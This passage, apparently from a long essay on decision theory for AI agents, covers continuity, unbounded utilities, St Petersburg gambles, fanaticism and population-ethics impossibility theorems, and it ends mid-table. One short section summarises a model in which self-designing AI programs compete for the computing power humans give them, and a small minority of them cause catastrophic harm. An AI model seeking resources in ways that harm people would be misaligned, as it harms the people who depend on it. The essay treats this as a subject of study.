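Reading a missing continuation as death or as ignorance can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 1, and a risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the history before the reward arrives. With discount weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. If a missing continuation means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case after the history ends is a reward of 1 at every remaining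 step. Their formula then values always taking the risk at 4/3, so the agent takes it. The two readings agree if the lowest possible reward is 0.

Treating the missing probability as ignorance also removes the problem with the scale. The agent then compares only endless histories, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

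On the death reading, the designer must also assign utilities to histories that end, and continuity restricts those utilities too. A history that ends very late must have almost the same utility as an endless history that agrees with it up to that point. This excludes an agent whose only goal is never to die, because its utility would be 1 for surviving forever and 0 for dying, however late.

### What continuity costs

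A continuous objective can satisfy finite anonymity only if it gives every stream the same utility. This follows from the definitions and is not taken from any of the cited works, although closely related results have been published.

Suppose a utility function is continuous and satisfies finite anonymity, and let C = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Swapping C's second entry with its fifth, and its fourth with its seventh, gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, ...). This agrees with A = (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) in the first four places, and with more swaps we can make it agree with A in as many initial places as we like. By finite anonymity, every rearranged stream has the same utility as C. By continuity, the utilities of these streams must approach the utility of A. So C is exactly as good as A.

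Finitely many swaps can also make C begin with as many zeros as we like, so C is exactly as good as a stream of zeros. Then A is also exactly as good as the stream of zeros, which violates even weak Pareto because A is better at every time.

The argument extends to any two streams. We can build a third stream in which every utility level from the first two occurs infinitely often, and finitely many swaps will make it begin like either of them. All three must therefore have the same utility.

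Economists call the relevant notion of closeness the *product topology*. *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994) credits Efimov and Koshevoy, and Lauwers, with a similar result about rules that combine the preferences of infinitely many people. Under this topology, no continuous rule can both treat people alike and return x whenever everyone's preference is x. *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons* (Lauwers, 1997) finds that the product topology also conflicts with equity between generations, because the topology is myopic.

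Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, characterize the myopia that continuity in the product topology implies. They call an agent *eventually blind* if, whenever it prefers one stream to another, there is a date after which no improvement to the worse stream can reverse the preference, even if the improvements get larger the later they begin. Among the notions of continuity they consider, continuity in the product topology is the weakest that makes every agent eventually blind.

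Even the ordinary discounted sum is not continuous if rewards can be arbitrarily large. With weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a stream of k zeros followed by 2ᵏ at every later step is worth 1 for every k. As k grows, these streams match the all-zero stream for longer, but their value stays at 1 instead of approaching 0. The discounted sum is continuous if a single bound applies to all rewards.

*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives an example of what a guaranteed best policy can look like. Generations share a forest. If they all cut it at a sustainable rate, everyone gets 0.25 forever. Alternatively, the first n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, and the next n can cut as much as possible and get 1 each, after which the trees are extinct and everyone gets 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan of the second kind has n = 79, and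 its discounted sum is 21 per cent higher than that of the sustainable plan. At 0.999, n rises to 798 and the advantage is still 21 per cent, so the forest is still destroyed. As the factor approaches 1, the cutting starts later and later, and in the limit every generation gets 0.1, less than the 0.25 each would get under the sustainable plan.

One could instead use Diamond's version of continuity, which treats two streams as close when the largest gap between their matching entries is small. Lauwers recommends it for anyone who cares about equity, and the long-run average satisfies it along with finite anonymity. But this kind of continuity doesn't guarantee a best policy. If stopping at step n earned n/(n+1) at every later step instead of just once, the long-run average would also keep rising with n, but it would be 0 for an agent that never stopped.

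### Best policies without continuity

An impartial agent can still have a best policy even when its objective isn't continuous, because continuity is sufficient for one but not necessary. If stopping at step n earned 1 + 1/n instead, the undiscounted sum would still be discontinuous, because stopping very late would earn just over 1 and never stopping would earn 0, but the best policy would be to stop at once. An agent choosing among finitely many streams has a best option under any complete ranking. When there are finitely many situations and actions, a Blackwell optimal policy exists and also has the best long-run average.

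The existence proof uses only half of continuity. The limit policy's value must be at least the value that the policies on the list approach, but it can be higher. An objective can therefore jump upwards in the limit, but not downwards as it does in the stopping problem.

This weaker condition is compatible with impartiality. When the only utility levels are 1 and 2, Dubey and Laguzzi's method of counting from the bottom ranks the stream with fewer 1s higher and treats all streams with infinitely many 1s as tied. This ranking satisfies full anonymity and weak Pareto, so by the argument above it can't be continuous. For example, a million 2s followed by 1s forever ties with 1s throughout. But some available stream always has the fewest 1s, because any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member. An agent that can predict the results of its actions therefore always has a best policy.

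The guarantee also holds when outcomes depend on chance, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and observations and maximises the expected value of Dubey and Laguzzi's function. When a sequence of streams approaches a limit, some 1s may move ever further along the streams and disappear from the limit, but no extra 1s can appear there. The function can therefore only jump upwards at the limit.

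So finite anonymity, weak Pareto and a guaranteed best policy are compatible, at least with finitely many utility levels. But under this function, a best policy often exists only because of the ties described earlier, which can make every policy count as best.

### Settling for nearly the best

An agent without a best policy can aim to come within a small margin of the highest value that policies can approach. In the stopping problem, stopping at step 99 earns 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the limit. This is a sensible aim, and some policy can always meet it if there is a ceiling on what policies can achieve. But the objective doesn't determine the margin. Choosing 0.001 instead of 0.01 means stopping at step 999, which is better, and an even smaller margin would improve on that, so there is no best margin either.

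The agent also has to stick to its choice. At step 200, a plan to wait and stop at step 201 is still well within 0.01 of the limit. The same is true at every later step, so an agent that reconsiders at each step and accepts any plan within that margin may wait forever.

The agent that looks only two steps ahead, and so always plans to stop at the next step, faces a similar difficulty. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it treat its later selves as other players in a game. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan such that no single self would gain by deviating from it. The stopping problem has two such plans, one that stops at the first odd step and one that stops at the first even step. The second is better for the agent, giving it 2/3 instead of 1/2.

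With a continuous objective, approximation is much safer. For any margin, there is a single cutoff after which events can change the utility by no more than that margin. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the steps after the first 44 have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. An agent that plans the first 44 steps as well as possible and ignores the rest therefore loses less than 1 per cent of the highest possible total. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small errors in the discount weights, such as rounding errors, can reduce the agent's utility only slightly.

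Even AIXI has approximations of this kind, though they aren't practical. Wyeth and Hutter cite a result that a program can keep revising its estimate of a nearly best action and will eventually settle on one, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

A margin such as "within 0.01 of the best" is meaningful only if differences between utilities are meaningful. A complete ranking without numbers doesn't define those differences. Dubey and Laguzzi's function assigns numbers, but the differences between them depend on the order in which the benchmarks are listed, so a policy could be nearly best under one ordering and far from the best under another.

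Sometimes no policy is even close to the best. Suppose an agent chooses when to stop, and stopping at step n gives it a reward of 1 at each of the next n steps and 0 at every other step. No reward exceeds 1, but the undiscounted total is n, which has no upper limit. Whatever policy the agent picks, another gets a total at least a million higher. Unbounded totals can also make expected values diverge, so that the agent can't tell how good a given policy is.

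## Can an agent take expected values when outcomes are unbounded or infinite?

An agent that faces uncertainty usually ranks its options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. This sum can diverge even if every possible result has a finite value. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The gamble pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, and the payoff doubles with each further toss.

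| Toss with the first heads | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1024 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that each possible result of the game adds 1 to its expected value, which is infinite because there are infinitely many possible results. An agent that valued money in proportion to its amount would pay any finite price to play, although its chance of winning more than 1,000 is only 1 in 512.

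Streams can diverge in the same way, as in the earlier example of a future that is certain to end but has infinite expected length.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no outcome is exactly as good as the gamble, so it isn't worth an infinite amount. If the gamble paid nothing after n tosses without heads, its expected value would be n. The full gamble is better than each of these shortened versions, so it is worth more than any finite amount. But it is certain to pay a finite amount, so any outcome worth more than every finite amount, including one with a newly invented infinite value, is better than the gamble.

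### Why an open-minded agent can't avoid such gambles

An agent's own beliefs can contain a St Petersburg gamble. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that enters a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits its past observations, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each probability. If the agent's utility is a computable function of the number it gets back, its expected utility converges if and only if that function is bounded.

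De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended this to agents such as AIXI that act and observe repeatedly. Utility depends on the infinite sequence of perceptions. It is *computably unbounded from above* if a program can compute lower bounds on the utility of some sequences from their beginnings alone, and these bounds can be arbitrarily large. For example, utility could equal the number of lives saved, as shown on a display at the next step. When utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, it is undefined for every policy.

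The proof relies on short programs being able to output enormous numbers. Under a simplicity-weighted prior like AIXI's, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's probability, but a few extra bits can raise the payoff by a much larger factor. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function f satisfies f(n) ≥ B(n) for every n. If one did, we could write a program that finds its own position k in the list and outputs f(k) + 1. B(k) would then be greater than f(k), which is a contradiction. A similar argument shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

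For each program that sets a record, some environment reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers a utility at least as large as the record. A program can compute a lower bound on this environment's probability, so infinitely many of the records exceed 1 divided by the corresponding bound. In each of those cases, utility multiplied by probability is at least 1. The expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, as in the St Petersburg gamble.

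More experience doesn't help, because these environments fit whatever the agent has observed. Comparing only the differences between policies doesn't help either, because one can adapt the construction so that the vast utility arrives only after one particular action, and such environments exist for every action.

De Blanc lists four ways out:

- Utility could depend on the environment itself and not just on the agent's perceptions, though the argument might extend to some utilities of this kind.
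- Utility could be uncomputable. If the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. The agent couldn't calculate it, however.
- The agent could consider fewer environments. It would then have to rule out some computable environments before seeing any evidence.
- Utility could be bounded, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest approach.

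Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition implies that utility is bounded if the agent has finitely many actions and observations. If utility had no upper bound, there would be histories with utilities above 1, 2, 3 and so on. By compactness, a subsequence of these histories would converge to a limit history. Continuity would require their utilities to converge to the limit history's finite utility, which is impossible because they grow without bound.

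### Gambles that are better than themselves

An agent could try to rank gambles without assigning them numbers, but Russell and Isaacs show what can go wrong. Lin has ticket A for a St Petersburg gamble. Somebody across town offers her $100 plus ticket B, for a separate gamble with the same odds, in exchange for A. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid only $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses the exchange, as she would have whatever B had paid, and goes home $50 poorer.

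Her preferences violate the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Under this principle, if we can list all the possibilities, even in an infinite list, an option that is at least as good as another given each possibility, and better given at least one, is better overall. Lin prefers B given any result for A, and prefers A given any result for B, so the principle implies that each ticket is better than the other.

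The statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which is central to standard decision theory, is the same condition for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting it apply equally to endless lists. With either kind of list, an agent that violates the principle may choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, or pay to avoid learning something. Lin could protect herself by deciding in advance to make the exchange and sticking to her decision. Russell and Isaacs call this giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one special decision.

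*Countable Independence*, a similar principle for mixtures of gambles, implies that a mixture improves if we replace each of its components, even infinitely many, with something better. The St Petersburg gamble is a mixture of its possible payoffs, and also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Each copy is better than any of the payoffs, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

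Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a similar contradiction without assuming a utility function, a complete ranking or even transitivity. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. More precisely, a coin toss between the status quo and the next outcome is always better than the current outcome for certain. The numbers 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on follow this pattern, with 0 as the status quo. Take a gamble over these outcomes and replace each result with such a coin toss:

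| Probability | Original result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27 |

Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble should be better. But it is the same gamble as before, giving 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and 0 the rest of the time.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker principle is enough for a contradiction: a mixture of gambles is worse than the status quo if every gamble in it is worse, and better if every gamble in it is better. Suppose a gamble pays 1, -3, 9, -27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected value are 1/2, -3/4, 9/8, -27/16 and so on. Pairing them from the start gives only negative totals, but leaving the 1/2 on its own and pairing the rest gives only positive totals.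 The gamble would therefore be both worse and better than the status quo.

Christiano thinks the easiest option is to give up unbounded utilities, but doubts that people can simply reject preferences they have. An agent could instead treat any two infinitely good gambles as incomparable, but then it would have no reason to want an extra dollar in every possible world. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

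One could also allow only gambles with finitely many possible results. Christiano replies that this is hard to maintain if an agent might face infinitely many decisions. The agent's parents influence how it would make each of those decisions, so their choices have infinitely many possible results.

Some commenters on Christiano's post suggest that enormous payoffs may be improbable enough to keep expected values finite, but de Blanc's theorem shows that a simplicity-weighted prior doesn't make them that improbable. One could add a penalty for hypotheses that give a single decision influence over a vast number of people. Another commenter objects that a universe could also contain that many people making ordinary decisions. The stakes would be just as large, but the penalty wouldn't apply because no single decision would have unusual influence.

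### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Unbounded value also causes problems for gambles with only two possible results. In Beckstead and Thomas (2023), *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, and then offers further exchanges. Each one multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

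Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any ranking of gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness.** For any finite good and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite good that is better at that probability than the original good for certain.
- **Timidity.** A slight fall in the probability of some payoff can outweigh any finite increase in its size.
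- **Non-transitivity.** One gamble can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first gamble being better than the third.

If a ranking isn't timid, we can keep reducing the probability slightly and raising the payoff enough to compensate, until the probability is as small as we like. If the ranking is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above getting the original payoff for certain, so the ranking is reckless.

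A reckless agent can easily become obsessed with infinite goods. For any finite good and any chance above zero, however small, it prefers that chance of some larger finite good to getting the smaller one for certain. An infinite good is better still, so the agent also prefers the same chance of an infinite good to the certain finite one. If one option has a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless happy future and another has none, no finite benefit can make up the difference.

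Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, discusses the parallel claim that, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. Ord suspects that the answer to such fanaticism is that morality can demand only so much, so it may be better to take a tiny chance of a huge gain but permissible not to. That doesn't help an agent whose only rule is to choose the best option.

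Intuition may be a poor guide here, since in an experiment Russell and Isaacs mention, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. But Beckstead and Thomas also have an argument against recklessness that doesn't depend on intuitions about large numbers. For any reckless ranking, they construct a version of the St Petersburg gamble that is better, on that ranking, than each of its possible results. The agent must then reject one of two principles. One is that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every result the other could have. The other is that a gamble is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well.

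Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If we describe the results of an act in enough detail, each one has a tiny probability, so the agent would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores only the extreme ends of the range of results, except to break ties. Even then, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

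### What bounded utility changes

A ceiling on utility prevents all these divergences. Suppose the utility of n good lives is n/(n+1000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A St Petersburg gamble that pays in lives is then worth less than a guaranteed 10 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of infinitely many lives has an expected utility of at most 0.000001, about a thousandth of the utility of a single life.

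A ceiling need not change how an agent ranks outcomes that are certain, because more lives are still better. But it does make the value of creating or saving a life depend on how many others exist. The first life adds about 0.001, which is four times as much as the 1,001st and about a million times as much as a life added to a population of a million.

If utility has a ceiling, the number of people who already exist can reverse an ordinary choice. Suppose an agent can add 1,000 good lives for certain or take a 60 per cent chance of adding 2,000. If nobody else exists, the certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. If a million people already live in a distant galaxy, the gamble adds about 20 per cent more expected utility than the certain option. Ord objects to a ceiling on utility because the agent needs to know about the people in that galaxy to decide, even though the choice doesn't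 affect them.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid ranking depends on unaffected people in a similar way, whether or not it uses a utility function. A ceiling can also make an agent extremely cautious. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are close to the ceiling, and a coin toss yields either those years or an hour of misery. Increasing the happy years to 10⁸⁰ might not make up for adding one second to the misery.

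An agent whose utility has a ceiling may still take some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose past seems to have been as good as its present, though historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. The agent can choose an act that benefits everyone alive if the accepted history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if it is false. If the history is true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The agent may therefore choose the second act, even though the conspiracy is very unlikely.

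If we extend the formula n/(n+1000) to infinity by taking the limit, a world with infinitely many good lives has a utility of 1 whatever the agent does. This bounded utility function therefore leads to the paralysis that Bostrom described. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is also bounded and avoids this paralysis, but only by favouring earlier rewards.

Russell and Isaacs find that Countable Independence allows infinite values. They prove that a complete, transitive ranking of gambles satisfies the principle exactly when it compares expected values on an ordered list of bounded scales, using lower scales only to break ties. For example, someone who finds a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park would compare the chances of going to the aquarium, and consider the park only if those chances were equal. This ranking satisfies the principle but keeps the swamping problem,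 since any increase in the chance of the aquarium outweighs any difference in the chance of the park.

Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their own principles. Suppose Methuselah would take any positive chance of extra life, however small, over a guaranteed dollar, as long as it offered enough extra years. This seems reasonable, but it means his utility is unbounded. There is then a gamble over finite lifespans that he would prefer to any finite lifespan, and it leads him into the same trouble as Lin. I don't think either intuition clearly wins, and Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to conclude.

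### An infinite expected value

Ord keeps unbounded utility and assigns the St Petersburg gamble an infinite hyperreal value. He takes the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3, ... in order and keeps a running total of each payoff times its probability, which gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, and so on. After payoff n, the total is log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω rounded down, where ω is the value of the endless stream A = (1, 1, 1, ...). A half chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much, as we would want.

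This value is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω, so Ord's method violates the continuity axiom of expected utility. Since the gamble ranks between nothing and A, the axiom requires some mixture of nothing and A to be exactly as good as the gamble. But any positive real chance of A is better than the gamble, and a zero chance is worse. Ord thinks it reasonable either to give up the axiom or to allow infinitesimal probabilities.

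The result also depends on how one arranges the sum. Adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., or ω. Ord's arrangement by payoff can give a better gamble a lower value. Suppose a second gamble always pays 1 more than St Petersburg, so its payoffs are 3, 5, 9 and so on. When we have counted payoffs up to 8, the original has a total of 3, but the second has only 2.75 because its payoff of 9 isn't included yet. The second gamble's total is also slightly lower at every other power of 2, so its value is lower if the powers of 2 form a large set under the ultrafilter.

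Ord suggests a more promising method, which arranges the possible results from worst to best and adds up their payoffs across the range of probabilities from 0 to 1. The better gamble is then ahead by 1, less an infinitesimal amount. But Russell and Isaacs's objection remains. Whatever infinite value the gamble has, the agent should be willing to trade a guaranteed outcome of that value for the gamble, even though the gamble is sure to pay less. Ord's best guess is that one has to give up this version of the sure-thing principle in infinite cases. His numbers remove one reason for bounding utility, that infinite expected values all look the same, but the conflict with dominance remains.

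### Risks to infinitely many people

Uncertainty makes Pareto principles harder to satisfy in infinite worlds. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe a conflict between a Pareto principle, that what is better for everyone is better overall, and *statewise dominance*, that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. They find that the conflict affects many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value theory.

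The principles can conflict when we apply Pareto to people's prospects. Suppose infinitely many people each have utility 1 and are divided into groups of 6, 36, 216 and so on. An agent can leave them alone or toss a coin until it lands heads. If the coin first lands heads on toss s, everyone in group s rises to 2, and a random third of the next group falls to 0. If heads comes up on the first toss, 6 people gain and 12 lose.

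However the coin lands, twice as many people lose as gain, and each gains or loses the same amount. The sum of differences therefore ranks every possible result below leaving everyone alone. But the gamble improves each person's prospects. People in the first group can only gain. Those in the second group have a 1/4 chance of gaining and a 1/6 chance of losing, those in the third have chances of 1/8 and 1/12, and the ratio is the same for every later group. Pareto for prospects therefore ranks the gamble above leaving everyone alone, while statewise dominance ranks it below.

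The earlier conflict between Pareto and full anonymity involved rearranging infinitely many people. In this gamble, every possible result changes the utility of only finitely many people, and everyone's utility stays between 0 and 2. Bounding individual utilities therefore doesn't help, because the number of people affected has no upper limit. An agent could instead use a bounded score for the whole world. But if each result of the gamble scored below the status quo, the gamble's expected score would be lower too, so the agent would refuse a gamble that was better for everyone in advance.

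### Averages in a population of AI systems

An average over a population is also a weighted sum, so extreme values can dominate it in the same way. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors. A program's *fitness* is the amount of computing power that humans give its successors. If fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants like itself, fitness converges to the highest value the programs can reach.

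The programs' utility to humans may be correlated with fitness without being entirely predictable from it. Harris finds that if utility is bounded below, it converges to the value that maximal fitness predicts. Without a lower bound, catastrophic outcomes can occur even when fitness reaches its maximum. A shrinking minority of programs could cause this. If a share 1/t of the programs in generation t each did harm of t², that share would approach zero, but it would lower average utility by t, which grows without limit. A lower bound is sufficient for convergence, but utility might also converge in some cases without one.

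## What changes when the agent's choices also decide who exists?

Strong Pareto compares two outcomes person by person, so it can rank them only if some people exist in both. An agent whose acts affect who is born will often face outcomes with no people in common. Suppose one policy leads to the births of Ann, Bob and Carl, with lifetime utilities of 7, 5 and 2, and another leads to the births of Dee, Eve and Finn, with 6, 4 and 2. Nobody is better off under the first policy than under the second, because nobody lives under both, so strong Pareto does not rank the two policies.

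If we are impartial, so that it makes no difference who has which utility, we can compare the two lists as though they belonged to the same three people. The first policy is then better by Suppes-Sen dominance. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, uses a weaker principle of the same kind. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better, whoever the people are.

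This method fails when the populations differ in size, because three utilities cannot be matched one to one with four. We then need a view about the value of adding a person. A person's *welfare* is their lifetime utility, with zero set at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

### The mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 how quickly such views lead to trouble. His paradox compares three populations, here with made-up numbers:

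| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Extended | The same 1,000 people at 100, and 1,000 more at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| Equalised | 2,000 people at 65 | 130,000 | 65 |

- **A Pareto-like step.** Extended is at least as good as Original. Nobody in Original loses anything, and the newcomers have lives worth living. The step goes beyond Pareto because the newcomers have no welfare in Original to compare with.
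- **An egalitarian step.** Equalised is better than Extended, because it has a higher total and a higher average, and shares the welfare equally.
- **Transitivity.** Equalised is therefore better than Original.

We can now repeat the steps starting from Equalised. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people with a welfare of about 1.3 each, and this population is better than the 1,000 people at 100. The general result, which Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better.

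According to Arrhenius, Parfit doubted the Pareto-like step when the newcomers are much worse off than everyone else. That doubt alone doesn't block the argument, because the gap can be small. If the newcomers in each round have 90 per cent of the existing level, and everyone then moves to 96 per cent of that level, the same descent takes 106 rounds instead of ten.

Several theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius finds something hard to accept in each:

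| View | How it values a population | An awkward result |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Adds up everyone's welfare | The Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average | Takes the mean | With 1,000 people at 100, adding one person at -100 is better than adding 1,000 people at 90 |
| Critical level, here 5 | Adds up the amounts by which people exceed 5 | Adding one person at -1 is better than adding ten people at 4 |
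| Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise | Multiplies the average by a number that grows ever more slowly with population size | With one person at 100, adding one person at -1 can be better than adding two people at 1 |
| Theodore Sider's compromise | Adds up welfare from the best off downwards, counting each further person for less | Two people at 12 and 7 can be better than two people at 10 each |

The views in the average, critical-level and Ng rows all imply what Arrhenius calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

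### A cycle of four populations

Arrhenius went on to prove that no theory can avoid all results of this kind. He has several theorems, and Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, gives short proofs of six. The simplest concerns four conditions:

- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
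- **Dominance addition.** Adding people with good lives while making everyone else better off doesn't make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any number of people at a high level. If there are enough people at a low level, it is at least as good to move everybody to a given level in between.
- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population of people with lives barely worth living.

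Suppose that 1,000 people at 100 are a population of the kind that the quality condition requires. Call it Small.

| Population | Members | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| Mixed | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 99,000 more at 1 | At least as good, by dominance addition |
| Flat | 100,000 people at 2 | At least as good, by inequality aversion |
| Crowd | 100,000 people at 3 | Better, by egalitarian dominance |

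By transitivity, Crowd is better than Small. But the quality condition implies that Small is at least as good as Crowd, so the four conditions contradict each other. The number 99,000 gives Mixed and Flat the same total. The argument also works with any larger finite number of people at the low level, if someone requires more of them before accepting the inequality-averse step.

This difficulty arises even with finite populations, and it differs from the one in Basu and Mitra's theorem, where no social welfare function exists. Over finite populations, total welfare is well defined, a short program can compute it, and it satisfies every condition in the list except quality. A designer who wants a well-defined objective can therefore use total welfare, but has to accept the rankings it produces.

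### Weaker conditions

Inequality aversion asks a lot in one step, since 1,000 people fall from 101 to 2 so that others can rise from 1 to 2. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, keeps egalitarian dominance and replaces the rest with conditions that are harder to deny:

- **General non-extreme priority.** It is acceptable for one person to be slightly worse off if enough others have excellent lives instead of barely good ones.
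- **Non-elitism.** It is acceptable for one person to be slightly worse off if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
- **Weak non-sadism.** For some number of terrible lives, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those terrible ones.
- **Weak quality addition.** Whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

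Thomas's proof of a close relative starts with some people who have excellent lives and a large crowd at 3:

1. Part of the crowd rises to excellent lives and the rest sink to terrible ones. Many small applications of non-extreme priority make this at least as good.
2. A far larger number of people at 1 and 2 replace those with terrible lives, which is at least as good by weak non-sadism.
3. Everybody moves to 2. Many small applications of non-elitism make this at least as good.
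4. Everybody rises to 3, which is better by egalitarian dominance.

Everyone now has a welfare level of 3, including those who began with excellent lives. So adding enough barely good lives to the population is better than adding the excellent ones.

Deriving a contradiction with weak quality addition from there takes one more stage, and Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's version of it. Weak quality addition lets the number of terrible lives depend on who already exists, but Arrhenius's proof fixes that number and then enlarges the existing population. Thomas repairs the proof by using a slightly stronger condition, under which the same terrible lives must work for every existing population.

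These proofs rely on getting from excellent lives to terrible ones in finitely many small steps. Thomas's example of a small step is the welfare from eating one gram of chocolate. Someone who thinks that some losses are worse than any number of losses this small can therefore reject the theorems. They would then have to say where, between excellent and terrible lives, a tiny loss starts to matter more than any number of gains.

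Arrhenius's theorems hold even if we can measure and compare everyone's welfare exactly, so better information doesn't help either. In contrast, the usual response to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting is to allow comparisons between people's welfare, which the theorem assumes are impossible.

### Eckersley's case against utility functions

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applied these results to machines. A system that allocates scarce tests and doctors' time in a hospital trades off the length and quality of many lives, and autonomous weapons and software that advises courts on prisoners make similar trade-offs. The UK's National Health Service already scores such decisions by life-years gained, weighted by quality. The theorems apply to that score, and so to any machine that maximises it. Eckersley concludes that high-stakes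 systems "should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense".

One alternative is a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open. Eckersley proves that this can remove a cycle like the one above only if at least two of the cycle's comparisons are left open. If we left open only how Small compares with Crowd, the other three comparisons would still imply, by transitivity, that Crowd is better, so that comparison wouldn't be open.

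Eckersley mentions the philosopher John Broome's theory of a vague neutral level as one that seems to meet this requirement. In a simplified version, the critical level could be anything from 0 to 10, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher at every level in that range. Crowd beats Small if the level is 0 and loses badly if it is 10, so the two are incomparable. The same goes for Small and Mixed. Flat ties with Mixed at every level, and Crowd beats Flat at every level, so exactly two comparisons are open.

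The simplified theory may give up less than Eckersley's count suggests. Dominance addition requires only that Mixed be no worse than Small, and a population that is incomparable to Small is no worse than it. On that wording, the theory satisfies three of the four conditions outright and leaves only quality unsettled.

Arrhenius was sceptical of this solution in 2000 because, if we can compare people's welfare, it is unclear why anyone who cares only about welfare should find two populations incomparable. One answer, based on a range of critical levels, is that we may know exactly how good a life is for the person living it without knowing how good it must be to make the world better.

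A machine with such a ranking still needs a way to handle incomparable options. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or investigate further, but admits that none of these is ideal.

### Probabilities over complete rankings

Eckersley's other alternative is to keep complete rankings but spread probability over several of them. The machine might assign a 70 per cent probability to one outcome being better than another. This approach also requires a minimum amount of uncertainty. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in a cycle of n, so the probabilities of violating each comparison must add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is at least 25 per cent for the four populations.

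The minimum is attainable. Give equal probability to these four rankings, each of which breaks one comparison:

| Ranking, from worst to best | What it breaks |
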